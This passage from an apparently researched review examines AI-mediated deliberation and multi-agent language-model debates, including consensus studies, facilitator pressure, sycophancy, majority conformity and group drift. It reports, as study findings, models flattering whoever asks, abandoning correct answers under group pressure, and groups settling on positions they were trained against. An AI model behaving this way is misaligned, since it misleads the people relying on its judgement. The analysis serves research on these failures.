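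In 75 other groups, people rated one another's written opinions with no mediator, and agreement didn't increase, so reading what the others thought was evidently not enough to make groups converge. But the people who used the machine also learned which statement their group had ranked first, and this could create some pressure to conform. The researchers checked one version of this worry by counting how many of the statements leaned toward the majority. Groups that saw more of these statements did not move further toward the majority.

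Views still moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The side that started larger grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the smaller side grew in 20% to 26%. But the majority didn't dominate the drafts. Minority opinions made up 29% of the total. Using a numerical measure of where each text stood between the two sides, the researchers estimated that these opinions had a weight of 29% in the first draft and 36% in the revised one. The minority can therefore shrink even when a draft gives its opinions more weight than their share of the total.

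Tessler and colleagues also ran the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five of the nine, separate groups tended to move the same way. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The groups may have converged because they found the same arguments convincing, but they also shared a mediator, whose leanings could have swayed them all. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the way groups moved. This makes bias less likely but does not rule it out, since a draft can also influence people through what it emphasises or omits, not only through the side it favours.

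### Criticisms of the machine

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if the participants' opinions rest on a mistake, the draft may repeat it. A and B therefore need to settle how reliable the doctors' forecasts are before the mediator starts to write. Otherwise, everyone could end up approving a draft that contains the mistake.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* raises two further problems. First, the model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, so their simulated votes could go to the wrong drafts. The essay suggests showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct any errors. Second, a system that aims for endorsement may produce short, bland statements when the group is large. One proposed remedy for a thousand people is to find common ground at a hundred tables of ten, then within each cluster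 of ten tables, then across the clusters, so that people can inspect the text at every stage.

A draft can also be too bland when only two people are debating. A and B could both approve a text so vague that a doctor couldn't use it to decide whom to treat. An organiser can catch this by asking two people outside the debate to apply each draft to the case before anyone votes. If they choose different patients, the draft has not resolved the disagreement.

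CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. People who never meet can't build much trust, and the Knight Institute essay concedes that without trust, a policy everyone supports in principle may fail in practice. Trust matters more to an ethics committee whose members will work together next week than to strangers recruited online.

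### From 6% to 95% agreement

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, used a similar cycle with language models as the debaters and reported a far larger effect. Narration-of-Thought is a set of instructions that makes a model reason in the form of a story. The model names the protagonist, lists everyone with something at stake, follows the consequences of each option at least two steps ahead, states what is uncertain, and only then decides.

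In each debate, one model played three personas: the person who formally has to decide, the person most affected, and a third party. The full procedure had five rounds.

- **Round 0:** Each debater writes a statement in the story format.
- **Round 1:** The debaters exchange rebuttals.
- **Round 2:** Each restates a final position.
- **Round 3:** A moderator, which is a mediator in this report's terms, combines the positions into one proposal. Each debater can accept it, accept it with modifications, or reject it.
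- **Round 4:** The moderator writes a new proposal that addresses all the requested modifications. Each debater can only accept or reject it.

The researchers ran 100 debates, ten for each combination of five scenarios and two models (GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4o). A third model, GPT-4o-mini, was the moderator. They compared the full procedure with simpler designs:

| Design | Full consensus |
|---|---|
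| Debaters choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Debaters can propose actions of their own | 9% |
| Debaters can accept the moderator's proposal, accept it with modifications, or reject it | 0% |
| Debaters vote yes or no on a redrafted proposal | 95.1% |

Cooper and Velásquez conclude that the debaters revise their positions once the moderator has dealt with their objections. They think a debater that still votes no holds a position that no redraft can accommodate. Only four of the 246 votes were of this kind, all from personas whose interests the proposal damaged, such as a future pedestrian in a scenario about a self-driving car. The researchers suggest that an organisation could send only these objections to a human.

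### What the jump consists of

The 95.1% consensus rate is 78 of the 82 debates that reached the vote. The other 18 of the 100 debates never produced a first proposal, and counting them as failures gives 78%. Debates most often failed to reach the vote in the hospital allocation scenario, the one closest to the ventilator case. With GPT-5.4-nano as the debater, only four of that scenario's ten debates reached the vote, and all four ended in consensus.

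These exclusions explain little of the increase, however. When the researchers repeated the GPT-5.4-nano debates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as moderator, all 50 reached the vote and 44 (88%) ended in consensus, including all ten hospital debates. The 95.1% is also less precise than a rate from 82 independent debates would be, because the researchers used only five scenarios and ran each one many times.

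A larger problem is that "full consensus" has two meanings in the table. In the first two designs, the debaters had to arrive at the same action themselves, while in the last two they had to approve a text that someone else had written. When debaters could propose their own actions, only 9% of debates ended in consensus, yet the moderator could combine the positions into a coherent proposal in 82%. Many of these debaters may already have been close to agreement and only lacked a common text.

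Between the third design and the fourth, the moderator rewrote the proposal to meet the objections, and the debaters also lost the option to accept with modifications. Nobody rejected the proposal in the third design. Full consensus was 0% only because every debater asked for some change. If "accept with modifications" counts as acceptance, agreement was 100% before the redraft and 95.1% after it. A debater that wants one more clause will probably vote yes if the only alternative is to reject the whole plan, so much of the jump in full consensus could have occurred without any redraft.

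Even if the redraft did cause B to accept, the acceptance would not show that B's position had changed. Suppose B says "I accept if the odds are 70 to 30", and the next draft has those odds. B votes yes because the draft now meets B's condition. To show a change of position, B would have to accept something B had earlier refused and say what made the difference.

The researchers repeated the experiment on 30 everyday dilemmas, with GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debaters. Of the 60 debates, 22 reached agreement before the final vote, and 35 of the remaining 38 reached full consensus by voting. The paper reports this as 100% "combined convergence", but those add up to 57 of 60 debates, or 95%, so the 100% figure must be based on a looser standard than unanimity.

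### The missing control

Two comparisons in the appendices bear on why consensus was high. One, the change of moderator described above, shows that the high consensus did not depend on GPT-4o-mini. But both moderators answered the objections and ended with a yes-or-no vote, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the answers from that of the vote.

The other comparison varied the debaters' instructions and kept the procedure the same, with 60 debates for each version. The final vote reached full consensus in 52% of debates with the story format, 63% with a plain instruction to think step by step, and 32% with a version of that instruction that another model had rewritten to improve it. Debaters given the rewritten instruction voted no 38 times, which counts against the simplest suspicion, that models will accept anything when they can only say yes or no.

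It also makes 95% look less typical. The story format did worse than the plain instruction, as Cooper and Velásquez acknowledge, so it can't be what makes debaters agree. The 52% may be somewhat too low for comparison, though, because 18 of the 60 story-format debates apparently never reached the final vote. The researchers counted 126 final votes for that format, which is three in each of 42 debates. If all the recorded consensus came from those 42, the rate among them was about 74%.

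To find the cause of the jump, an experimenter would need to vary the draft and the voting options separately:

| Proposal | Accept, modify or reject | Accept or reject |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 0% full consensus, no rejections | Not tested |
| Redraft that answers the objections | Not tested | 95.1% full consensus |
| Redraft that ignores the objections | Not tested | Not tested |

The bottom right cell is the deciding test. The moderator would rewrite the first proposal without seeing the objections, matching the ordinary redraft in length and polish as closely as possible, and the debaters would vote yes or no. If 90% of these debates also ended in consensus, answering the objections would explain very little of the agreement, but if only 40% did, it would explain a great deal. Holding a yes-or-no vote on the first proposal would be easier, since the text already exists, but it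 wouldn't rule out the possibility that debaters prefer any second draft because it looks more finished.

Something close to this test was done with 50 groups, where only some of the Habermas Machine's drafts used the critiques. The results suggest that answering objections has a real effect on people. But participants ranked the drafts against each other, so the results don't show whether they would have voted against a draft that ignored their critiques. Language models may also respond differently from people.

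### When to force a yes or no

A real decision eventually needs a yes-or-no vote, because a hospital that has to act immediately can't "accept with modifications." But a yes can mean anything from enthusiasm to mild dislike, and it also depends on what the voter expects to happen if the proposal fails. With the same moral view, B should reject a 70 to 30 lottery if B expects an equal lottery after a failed vote, but accept it if B expects the younger patient to get the ventilator outright.

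The organiser should therefore tell everyone the fallback in the same words before the vote. When they vote, each debater can also privately rate the proposal from 0 to 10 and list any changes they still want. If B votes yes, rates the plan 4, and still wants equal odds, the hospital has a decision it can use, and the judge knows that B hasn't adopted A's view.

If a debater's objection leads to a change, the organiser should also check whether the new wording meets it. Cooper and Velásquez report that the redrafts addressed 2.98 of the three requested modifications on average. That is impressive if the requests were compatible, but if they conflicted, the moderator could have "addressed" them all only by giving each side less than it asked for or by using vague wording. The researchers warn that "procedural multi-stakeholder convergence is not stakeholder consent".

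### People who were not asked for a joint text

Bomhof, Smids and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments*, found it much harder to reach agreement. They held three dialogues in the Netherlands about new medicines that public insurance doesn't yet cover because the government is still assessing them or negotiating the price. Each dialogue brought together seven or eight people, including a doctor, an insurer, a patient representative, a policymaker and someone from the pharmaceutical industry.

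The participants considered three options: let a third party such as the manufacturer pay, let patients pay for themselves, or give nobody access. They received a sheet of arguments in advance. At the meeting, they used stickers to mark their view of each option on a five-point scale, discussed each option for about an hour, and then marked their views again. The moderator asked whether and where they agreed but did not push them further when their views were opposed.

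After four hours, the groups had not reached a consensus on access, but they agreed on some procedural points and values, such as being open about how patients can get a medicine and considering both individual and collective interests. These are easier to agree on because they leave open who gets the medicine. Bomhof and colleagues doubt that consensus should be the ultimate goal, since reasonable people in a democracy will continue to hold irreconcilable moral views.

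The 95% came from language models and the Utrecht result from people, but the procedures also differed. Nobody in Utrecht drafted a compromise, collected changes to it and held a yes-or-no vote. If someone had, many participants might have voted for the text without moving their stickers.

The dialogues also show how a mediator's choice of example could sway people. One participant opposed letting patients pay for themselves but found it acceptable for a four-year-old girl with a neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, and was puzzled by his own reaction. In another dialogue, a patient representative described being ill and unable to get an effective medicine, and the others then spoke more in favour of access. Bomhof and colleagues connect this with the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to help a particular person more readily than a statistical one. A mediator who opens the ventilator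 proposal by describing the older patient's grandchildren may win votes for a lottery without adding a reason for one, so the proposal should include personal details about both patients or neither.

### Facilitators as a source of pressure

Human facilitators often push for agreement as part of their job. In *A 4-Site Public Deliberation Project on the Acceptability of Youth Self-Consent* (Draucker, Carrión and colleagues, 2025), 88 people in four American cities discussed whether minors should be able to join HIV prevention trials without a parent's permission. The researchers used six principles of good deliberation to classify 735 transcribed remarks by the 18 facilitators. "Compromise or movement toward consensus" was the largest category, with 242 remarks.

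In 149 of these, the facilitator encouraged consensus or asked the participants to describe it. Facilitators asked, for example, whether people were "on the same page" or what trade-offs they would accept to agree. Draucker and colleagues counted this as good practice, and it may be for a group that has to produce recommendations. But it also puts pressure on participants to converge, which matters to a judge who wants to know whether arguments changed anyone's mind. The facilitators did tell participants that they didn't have to agree.

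In the other 93 remarks, the facilitator told the group what its consensus was, often without asking first. At the end of the Chicago sessions, one facilitator summarised the common ground "in the interest of time", including the view that minors over 16 could consent for themselves. The facilitator had promised to take corrections, but the session ended before anyone could discuss them, so the summary alone does not show whether the group agreed with it.

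A smaller intervention can have a similar effect. In Tampa, a participant suggested that teachers could identify students who might be eligible for a study. A facilitator replied that teachers could also judge whether a student understood enough to consent, which is a different and more controversial role. The participant answered, "I completely agree." We can't tell whether the facilitator persuaded the participant, drew out a view the participant already held, or was hard to contradict.

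Facilitators' habit of stating the consensus themselves seems hard to break. Before the Chicago sessions, the team held extra training and told facilitators to have a participant from each small group report its conclusions. Facilitators in Chicago still stated the consensus themselves in 47 of their 91 remarks about consensus, compared with 34 of 92 in Denver, the previous city. The sessions differed in other ways, and Draucker and colleagues warn against treating the counts as exact measures of quality. They also did not measure how much the facilitators' remarks changed participants' views.

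A language-model mediator states the group's consensus every time it writes a draft, which is what the researchers marked people down for doing. The Habermas Machine reduced this problem by offering several statements, collecting critiques in private and letting the group rank the results. In surveys, its users almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. That is reassuring, but people don't always notice what has influenced them.

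Before seeing any draft, A and B should each write down what they think they agree on. The mediator can then base the first draft on the points in both lists and mark everything else as the mediator's own suggestion. The organiser should also get the mediator's own verdict beforehand, as with the debaters. If the mediator would treat the younger patient and the drafts keep moving toward that choice, a second mediator with the opposite leaning should write a draft from the same positions and objections. A and B can then choose between the two drafts, and they should have time to correct the one they choose before the meeting ends.

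## How debaters come to agree without being persuaded

Suppose B, who wanted to draw lots for the ventilator, ends the debate by accepting A's verdict. A's arguments may have convinced B, but B could also have agreed out of sycophancy, under pressure from a majority, or because the whole group drifted in one direction. Each of these leaves a different trace in the record.

| Cause | What moves the debater | Sign in the record |
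|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Who is on the other side of the conversation | The verdict changes when the other party takes the opposite side |
| Majority pressure | How many others hold a view | The verdict changes with the split, even if the arguments stay the same |
| Group drift | The process of discussion | The group ends up outside the range of its starting positions, or moves the same way from different ones |

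More than one pressure to conform can operate in the same debate. A sycophantic model that faces three opponents is pushed to give in both by its tendency to agree and by being outnumbered, whatever the opponents argue.

### How training rewards agreement

After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on human judgements. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, and the training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. Suppose someone who favours the younger patient compares two equally good answers, one that agrees with them and one that doesn't. If people like this choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, that slight preference adds up over thousands of comparisons, and the model learns it. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) traces sycophancy to training that rewards agreement in this way.

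Moral conflicts show sycophancy clearly because people on either side can ask a model about the same conflict. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) summarises earlier tests, including *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), in which models affirmed both sides of one moral conflict depending on who was asking. Each answer may be well argued, so the sycophancy only becomes visible when someone compares the two.

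This behaviour can affect people before they enter a debate. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that people who use a sycophantic model become less inclined to help others and more reliant on the model. A committee member who has discussed the case with a chatbot may therefore arrive less willing to concede.

### Who the view seems to come from

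A model's habit of agreeing with users could carry over to debates between models, because another debater's answer arrives in much the same form as a user's message. Wang and Koch tested how much the apparent source of an answer matters. They first measured how likely a model was to give each answer to 78 moral dilemmas, on a seven-point scale from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B". Then they showed it a position it had not favoured, described as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user, or another AI. They counted the model as adopting the position if it was now more likely to give that answer than its original favourite.

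| Model | Described as its own answer | As the user's | As another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

GPT-4o adopted a user's answer more than twice as often as another AI's. Neither answer came with an argument, so the difference was due to the source. An organiser who pastes debater A's message into debater B's input without saying that it comes from another model may therefore make B more sycophantic.

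The gaps are much smaller in newer models. All five newer models still followed an answer described as their own more often than another AI's, by between 5 and 27 percentage points. GPT-5.4 adopted a position described as its own earlier answer in 12% of trials, and Qwen-3.7-Max did so in 42%, the highest rate of the five.

The researchers traced the effect to the word "your". Removing it from "Note that your previous answer was X" made models less likely to adopt X, while removing "Note that" made no significant difference. When the researchers then argued for a model's original preference, seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of the positions they had adopted, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. A model can therefore stick with a position it never chose. A mediator who writes "as you said earlier" about a claim B never made could lead B to adopt and defend it.

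### Models do not agree with everything

The models Wang and Koch tested did not simply agree with any view put to them. In another experiment, the researchers reminded each model of its answer and then gave it an argument for a position between one and six points away. When the position was one or two points away, the model's average answer moved 30% to 50% of the way toward it. When the position was four or more points away, the average answer moved only 7% to 24% of the way.

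An argument for a view two points away on the scale moved the answer by about 0.6 to 1 point, and an argument for a view four points away moved it no further, by about 0.3 to 1 point. To check whether the arguments for distant views were simply worse, the researchers had another model rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity. Controlling for these ratings, along with length and tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%.

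Two models that start close together can therefore settle on a position between them without either having a good reason to move. Navajas and colleagues found that groups of people also agreed more often when their ratings started close. Agreement between debaters who began far apart is somewhat harder to explain by accommodation alone. The effect of starting distance may also be limited to value judgements. On 17 factual questions, three of the four models tested showed no significant effect, though so few questions make this a weak comparison.

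### Disagreement collapse

Yao and colleagues tried to measure how much sycophancy damages a debate. They had two or three debaters discuss multiple-choice questions with known answers over five rounds. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama 3.3-70B, or a mixture. The researchers looked at debates in which the debaters disagreed and at least one started with the right answer. They call it disagreement collapse when such a debate ends without every debater having the right answer, and the collapse rate is the share of these debates that end this way.

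The table shows results for 1,000 questions from MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For groups that mixed two models, the single-model column shows the better model's result.

| Debaters | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy after debate | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| Two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% | 62.1% |
| One of each | 66.5% | 65.8% | 55.3% |
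| Three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% | 31.7% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% | 27.5% |

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, debating pairs did worse than a single model. Their collapse rates were 80% to 86%, meaning they lost most of the right answers that one side already had.

These rates do not measure sycophancy, though. A debate that ends in disagreement also counts as a collapse, so two debaters who never changed their minds would score 100%, while a pair who always tossed a coin to choose between their answers would score 50%. Adding a judge who picks one debater's answer cut the rate for two copies of Qwen on MMLU Pro to 45.8%, but some of that drop follows from the definition, because a debate settled by a judge can't end in disagreement.

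To get closer to the cause, the researchers recorded how often debaters abandoned a right answer during a disagreement. They also had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score each debater from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). Across the CommonsenseQA set-ups, the two measures had a correlation of 0.902, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't settle the cause, because the measures overlap. GPT-5-mini looked for debaters who changed their answers to match others without reasoning for themselves, and a debater who abandons a right answer in a two-way disagreement has usually switched to the other debater's answer. A debater who was sincerely persuaded by a bad argument could raise both measures.

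Better evidence comes from deliberately changing how the debaters behave. Yao and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony before accuracy. Two Qwen peacemakers scored lowest of all Qwen pairs on CommonsenseQA, at 81.98%, compared with 83.87% for the best pair. The difference looks small partly because the scores cover every question, including those on which both debaters agreed from the start. The researchers recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, but when Qwen debated Llama on the same test, two troublemakers did best.

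The instructions may have encouraged deference even without a peacemaker. After the first answer, each debater received the others' solutions "as additional advice", and people tend to assume they should take advice. Someone running the ventilator debate should present A's message to B as an argument to assess.

The collapse rate is useless for that debate because the debate has no answer key. A judge can still look for the habits that Yao and colleagues associate with sycophancy, such as agreeing early, following whoever sounds most certain, and repeating another debater's phrases. None of these is decisive. For example, B might agree early because A's first argument was excellent.

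### Following the majority

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch published an experiment that became the standard demonstration of majority pressure. A participant joined a group to judge which of three lines matched a given length. Everyone else in the group was working for Asch, and on most trials they all chose the same wrong line. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants went along about 32% of the time. When Asch had one other person give the right answer, this fell to about 5.5%. The participant was still heavily outnumbered, so the drop came mostly from the majority no longer being unanimous.

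Conformity also depends on who the majority is. In a 1990 version of the experiment, participants who answered in public conformed 58% of the time when the others belonged to their own group, but only 8% when the others belonged to an outside group. If B is a nurse, three nurses who favour A's verdict may put far more pressure on B than three insurers making the same arguments.

Asch's original figures may not hold for everyone. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023), a study of whether people conform to groups of robots, notes that his participants were a small sample of young white men in 1950s America, and that some later attempts to repeat the result failed.

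People can't check a moral judgement by looking, as they can with the length of a line. Kundu and Cummins (2013) applied Asch's method to moral decisions and found that people's judgements moved toward those of the confederates. Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory (2025), in *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, likewise describe earlier research as showing that people tend to shift their moral views toward what they take to be the majority opinion.

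In their own experiment, which let people talk, they recruited 200 people in Israel in groups of four and analysed 47 of the 50 groups. Each person privately rated the action in ten dilemmas, such as killing one person to save many, from 1 (absolutely inappropriate) to 8 (absolutely appropriate). The group then had 140 seconds per dilemma to share views and agree on one rating. Afterwards, everyone rated the action again in private.

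The private ratings became less spread out, with their variance falling from 5.9 to 3.4. Members also moved toward the rating their group had agreed on, from an average of about 1.7 points away to about 0.8. (The paper reports these distances as averages of 6.7 and 3.3, but on an eight-point scale those figures make sense only as totals for four people.) The final ratings were private, so members were probably not just pretending to agree.

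Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory credit the exchange of arguments for the convergence, but their design can't separate its effect from that of conformity. Four people shared 140 seconds, about 35 seconds each, and began by stating their positions. There was no comparison group whose members saw each other's ratings without hearing the reasons. Each person also gave a final rating right after the group had settled on a number, and could simply repeat it. Groups whose members' brain activity was more synchronised in one region linked to language converged slightly more, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and a second measure of the same activity did not confirm it.

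### Majorities among models

Models can reach a consensus without exchanging arguments. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which 50 copies of a model each started with one of two random letters. At each step, one copy saw a list of the others' current letters and chose again, with no instruction to agree. After each copy had chosen about ten times, copies of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were unanimous in every trial. Copies of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached a consensus.

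This is a pure case of stance-only exposure, because there is no reason to prefer one letter to another. A good argument could also produce a vote of fifty to none, so we can't tell from the size of a majority how it came about. The researchers also found that copies followed the majority less closely as groups grew, though the strongest models could still agree in groups of over a thousand.

A model loses nothing by choosing one letter over another, and one with a view of its own might hold out. In a preprint, *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia gave models simple visual tasks, such as matching the length of a line, that the models always got right alone. Dolan reports that the models began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen them, and did so more readily if the group was made up of "scientists" or "judges" rather than "kids" or "chatbots".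 Labelling one of the personas in the ventilator debate a "senior consultant" could therefore win it more agreement than its arguments justify.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a second preprint from the same team, reports that models which behave as their developers intend when alone can settle as a group on positions they were trained against.

Other tests have found almost no conformity. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B ignored a unanimous wrong majority in nearly all of the 120 trials in each condition. gpt-oss-120B did too, but it conformed when the researchers told it that this was Asch's experiment. It may have been reproducing a famous result from its training text. The same could happen with well-known moral puzzles, so a less familiar case like the ventilator is a better test.

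The conflicting results come from different models and materials, and nobody has yet reconciled them. Small samples may also explain some of the conflict. A single switch could be chance, so *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model each question 100 times to estimate how often it gives each answer. However, its questions are fill-in-the-blank items in the style of an American college entrance test, which are very different from moral disputes.

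### Outnumbered on a moral question

Wang and Koch ran the test closest to a moral debate. One copy of a model judged a dilemma, read arguments from three other copies, and judged it again. The researchers controlled how many of the three supported the first copy's position. The table gives the change in the probability of the first copy's original answer for four of the seven models.

| Model | Three supporters | One supporter, two opponents | Three opponents |
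|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | +0.17 | +0.31 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.32 | +0.39 | +0.25 |
| Phi-4 | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

Phi-4, a small model, lost confidence with each additional opponent. The other three were most confident when they had one ally against two opponents, even more than when everyone agreed with them. When facing three opponents, the five more capable models gave their original answer a probability below one half in 41.5% of trials, while the two less capable models did so in 91.5%.

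Wang and Koch conclude that capable models judge more independently, but GPT-5.4 is a clear exception in their own figures. With three opponents, it lost 0.38, about as much as Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, the two weakest models in the experiment. It was also among the newest, so an organiser can't assume that a recent model will keep its position when alone. Jang and colleagues used a still newer model, GPT-6-sol, and many personas in their debates changed sides even though the groups started evenly split.

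The ally here also differs from Asch's in that it gave an argument, as did each opponent, while Asch's ally only named a line. With three opponents, the model received three arguments against its position and none for it, which might well move someone who weighed arguments honestly. To show majority pressure, an experiment would have to keep the arguments the same while changing the number of debaters behind them, for instance by attributing one argument against B's verdict first to one debater and then to three.

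### When the whole group drifts

A debater who conforms moves toward positions that others already hold. If five debaters start by rating drawing lots between 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale, conformity should keep their ratings in that range. Discussion can also move a group's ratings outside the range where they started.

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that six models gave more utilitarian ratings after group discussion than they did alone. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, rated an action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and argued for its rating. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, then each gave an argument and a rating privately. In most of the dilemmas, the action harmed someone to produce more good overall, so a higher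 rating was more utilitarian.

The researchers compared "personal" dilemmas, which involve direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, with "impersonal" ones, such as flipping a switch with the same result. In personal dilemmas, groups gave higher ratings than solo models. The odds of a rating above any given point were 1.81 times as high in groups (a difference of 0.594 in log-odds). If a solo model has a 30% chance of giving a 5 or more, that chance rises to about 44% in a group. In impersonal dilemmas, discussion made no significant difference.

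All six models shifted, by amounts ranging from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) to 1.65 for Gemma 3. But the shift depends on the kind of dilemma. In a separate set that contrasted harmful acts with harmful failures to act, Qwen3 groups became more willing to approve of acting, while Qwen2.5 groups became less willing.

One published discussion shows how the ratings can climb. In a wartime dilemma, a doctor in an occupying army will kill both of a parent's children unless the parent hands over one. The two copies initially rated handing over a child at 2 and 3. They praised each other's thoughtfulness and took turns raising their ratings to 4 and 5. One finished at 7, "completely acceptable", and the other at 6.

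It is hard to find an argument that explains this rise. The first message came with a rating of 2, even though it already contained the main considerations in favour, that the parent acts under duress and can save one child. Later messages added that the choice might leave lasting trauma, which if anything counts against it, and that it shows "moral resilience", which is praise for the parent more than a reason for the act. Each copy seems to have raised its rating because the other's was higher. This is a single example, but groups also took a more approving tone overall. An automatic classifier labelled 33% of group arguments as expressing approval, compared with 12% of solo ones.

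The instructions may have contributed, since groups were trying to reach a consensus and solo models were not. Groups also wrote far more, and writing at length about a dilemma could change a model's rating even without a partner. To check for this, Keshmirian and colleagues designed a condition in which one model repeatedly criticises and revises its own reasoning. Any organiser can run the same check by giving a lone debater as many rounds as the group.

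### Pairs with opposed outlooks

Debaters who start from different moral theories can drift the other way. Keshmirian and colleagues instructed some copies to reason as deontologists and others as utilitarians. Between the first round and the final joint discussion, pairs of deontologists moved toward utilitarian ratings (+0.377), while mixed pairs moved away from them (−0.323). Pairs of different models also became less utilitarian (−0.30), while pairs of identical models became more utilitarian (+0.29).

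The researchers present this variety as a way to undo the utilitarian shift, and it may be. But their result for mixed pairs is a reason for caution in the ventilator debate, where A and B are roughly such a pair. With one debater on each side, neither has a majority to follow. But if mixed pairs tend to move toward the deontologist's position whatever the case, B starts with an advantage unrelated to B's arguments. An organiser who sees B win would want to know whether B also wins in cases where the deontological argument is plainly weak.

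### How human groups differ

Human groups show a similar utilitarian shift, though the reasons appear to differ. Keshmirian and colleagues cite work by Rokosz and others (2025), who used dilemmas designed to separate how much people care about consequences, how much they care about moral norms, and how strongly they prefer not to act. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, while the other two factors stayed about the same. An earlier study linked the shift to reduced stress, since sharing a terrible decision may make it easier to accept. Human groups do not always become more utilitarian, however. In a study of how to divide limited resources, discussion led people to favour the worst-off. In the ventilator case, that could help either side, depending on who counts as worse off.

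The models varied much more. The researchers describe GPT-4.1 groups as readier to break a rule when the gain was large, and Qwen3 groups as more willing to break rules in general. They also report that groups became more impartial, giving strangers' welfare the same weight as that of people close to them. Their results by model do not fit this, because five of the six models scored lower on the impartiality scale in groups. Five of the six scored higher on the scale for willingness to harm someone for a greater good.

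### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

Conformity and drift can feed each other. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) models this with mathematics borrowed from the physics of magnets, where each atom tends to line up with the others while heat knocks it out of line. Debaters take the place of atoms, and four quantities matter:

- Initial bias is the way a model leans when it answers alone.
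- Conformity is how strongly the others' current verdicts pull on it.
- Noise is the randomness in its answers. Organisers can adjust this with a setting called temperature.
- Heterogeneity is how much the debaters differ from one another.

The paper predicts that a group will lock into a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold, which depends on the bias and the noise. A textbook version of this kind of model shows why a threshold exists. Let *m* be the share of the group that would currently treat the younger patient minus the share that would draw lots. Then, for each debater,

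odds of choosing the younger patient = *e*^(2(*b* + *Km*))

where *b* is the debater's own lean and *K* is conformity relative to noise. Suppose *b* is 0.05, so that a debater alone would choose the younger patient 52.5% of the time, and suppose 75% of the group currently does, so *m* = 0.5. If *K* is 0.5, the odds are *e*^0.6 = 1.8, which is a chance of 65%, and the majority shrinks. If *K* is 1.5, the odds are *e*^1.6 = 5, which is a chance of 83%, and the majority grows. In a large group, the shares settle as follows.

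| *K* | Share that ends up choosing the younger patient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 94%, or 8% if enough early answers favour the lottery |

The threshold in this version is *K* = 1. When *K* is below 1, discussion enlarges the lean somewhat. When *K* is above 1, discussion turns a lean too small to notice in one debater into near-unanimity, but a run of early answers can lock the group just as firmly into the opposite verdict. Lower noise raises *K*, so an organiser who lowers the temperature to get repeatable answers makes lock-in more likely.

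*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* found experimentally that the change is gradual rather than sudden in the small groups that most debates use. Mixing different debaters made it even more gradual. The paper tested its predictions on two artificial tasks and two realistic ones, investment decisions and models grading answers. None of the tasks was a moral dilemma, and the paper's model of debate allows only two verdicts, so debaters cannot compromise.

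This equation, like Sachdeva and van Nuenen's, counts verdicts but not arguments, so it can fit a group's votes well even if the debaters were reasoning carefully.

### When drift may be better reasoning

A group that changes its position has not necessarily gone wrong, since one purpose of discussion is to discover something. The utilitarian shift in models could be an improvement. Solo models rated direct harm as less acceptable than indirect harm, and discussion raised the ratings for direct harm without changing the ratings for indirect harm. Some consequentialists would say the groups reasoned better, because they think that pushing a person and flipping a switch are equally acceptable if they cause the same deaths, and that only emotion makes people see a difference. Many deontologists think that using someone's body as a means to save others is a distinct wrong, which the groups lost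 sight of. Whether the shift counts as progress therefore depends on the question that A and B are debating, so a judge can't use the direction of a shift to decide whether it was reasonable.

Some changes in judgement are hard to defend on any ethical theory. Keshmirian and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable even to actions with the worst overall outcomes. Utilitarian reasoning would have made them less favourable to those actions, so if the finding is right, the groups had become more willing to approve of actions in general. The paper's labels for those cases are inconsistent, so the finding needs checking.

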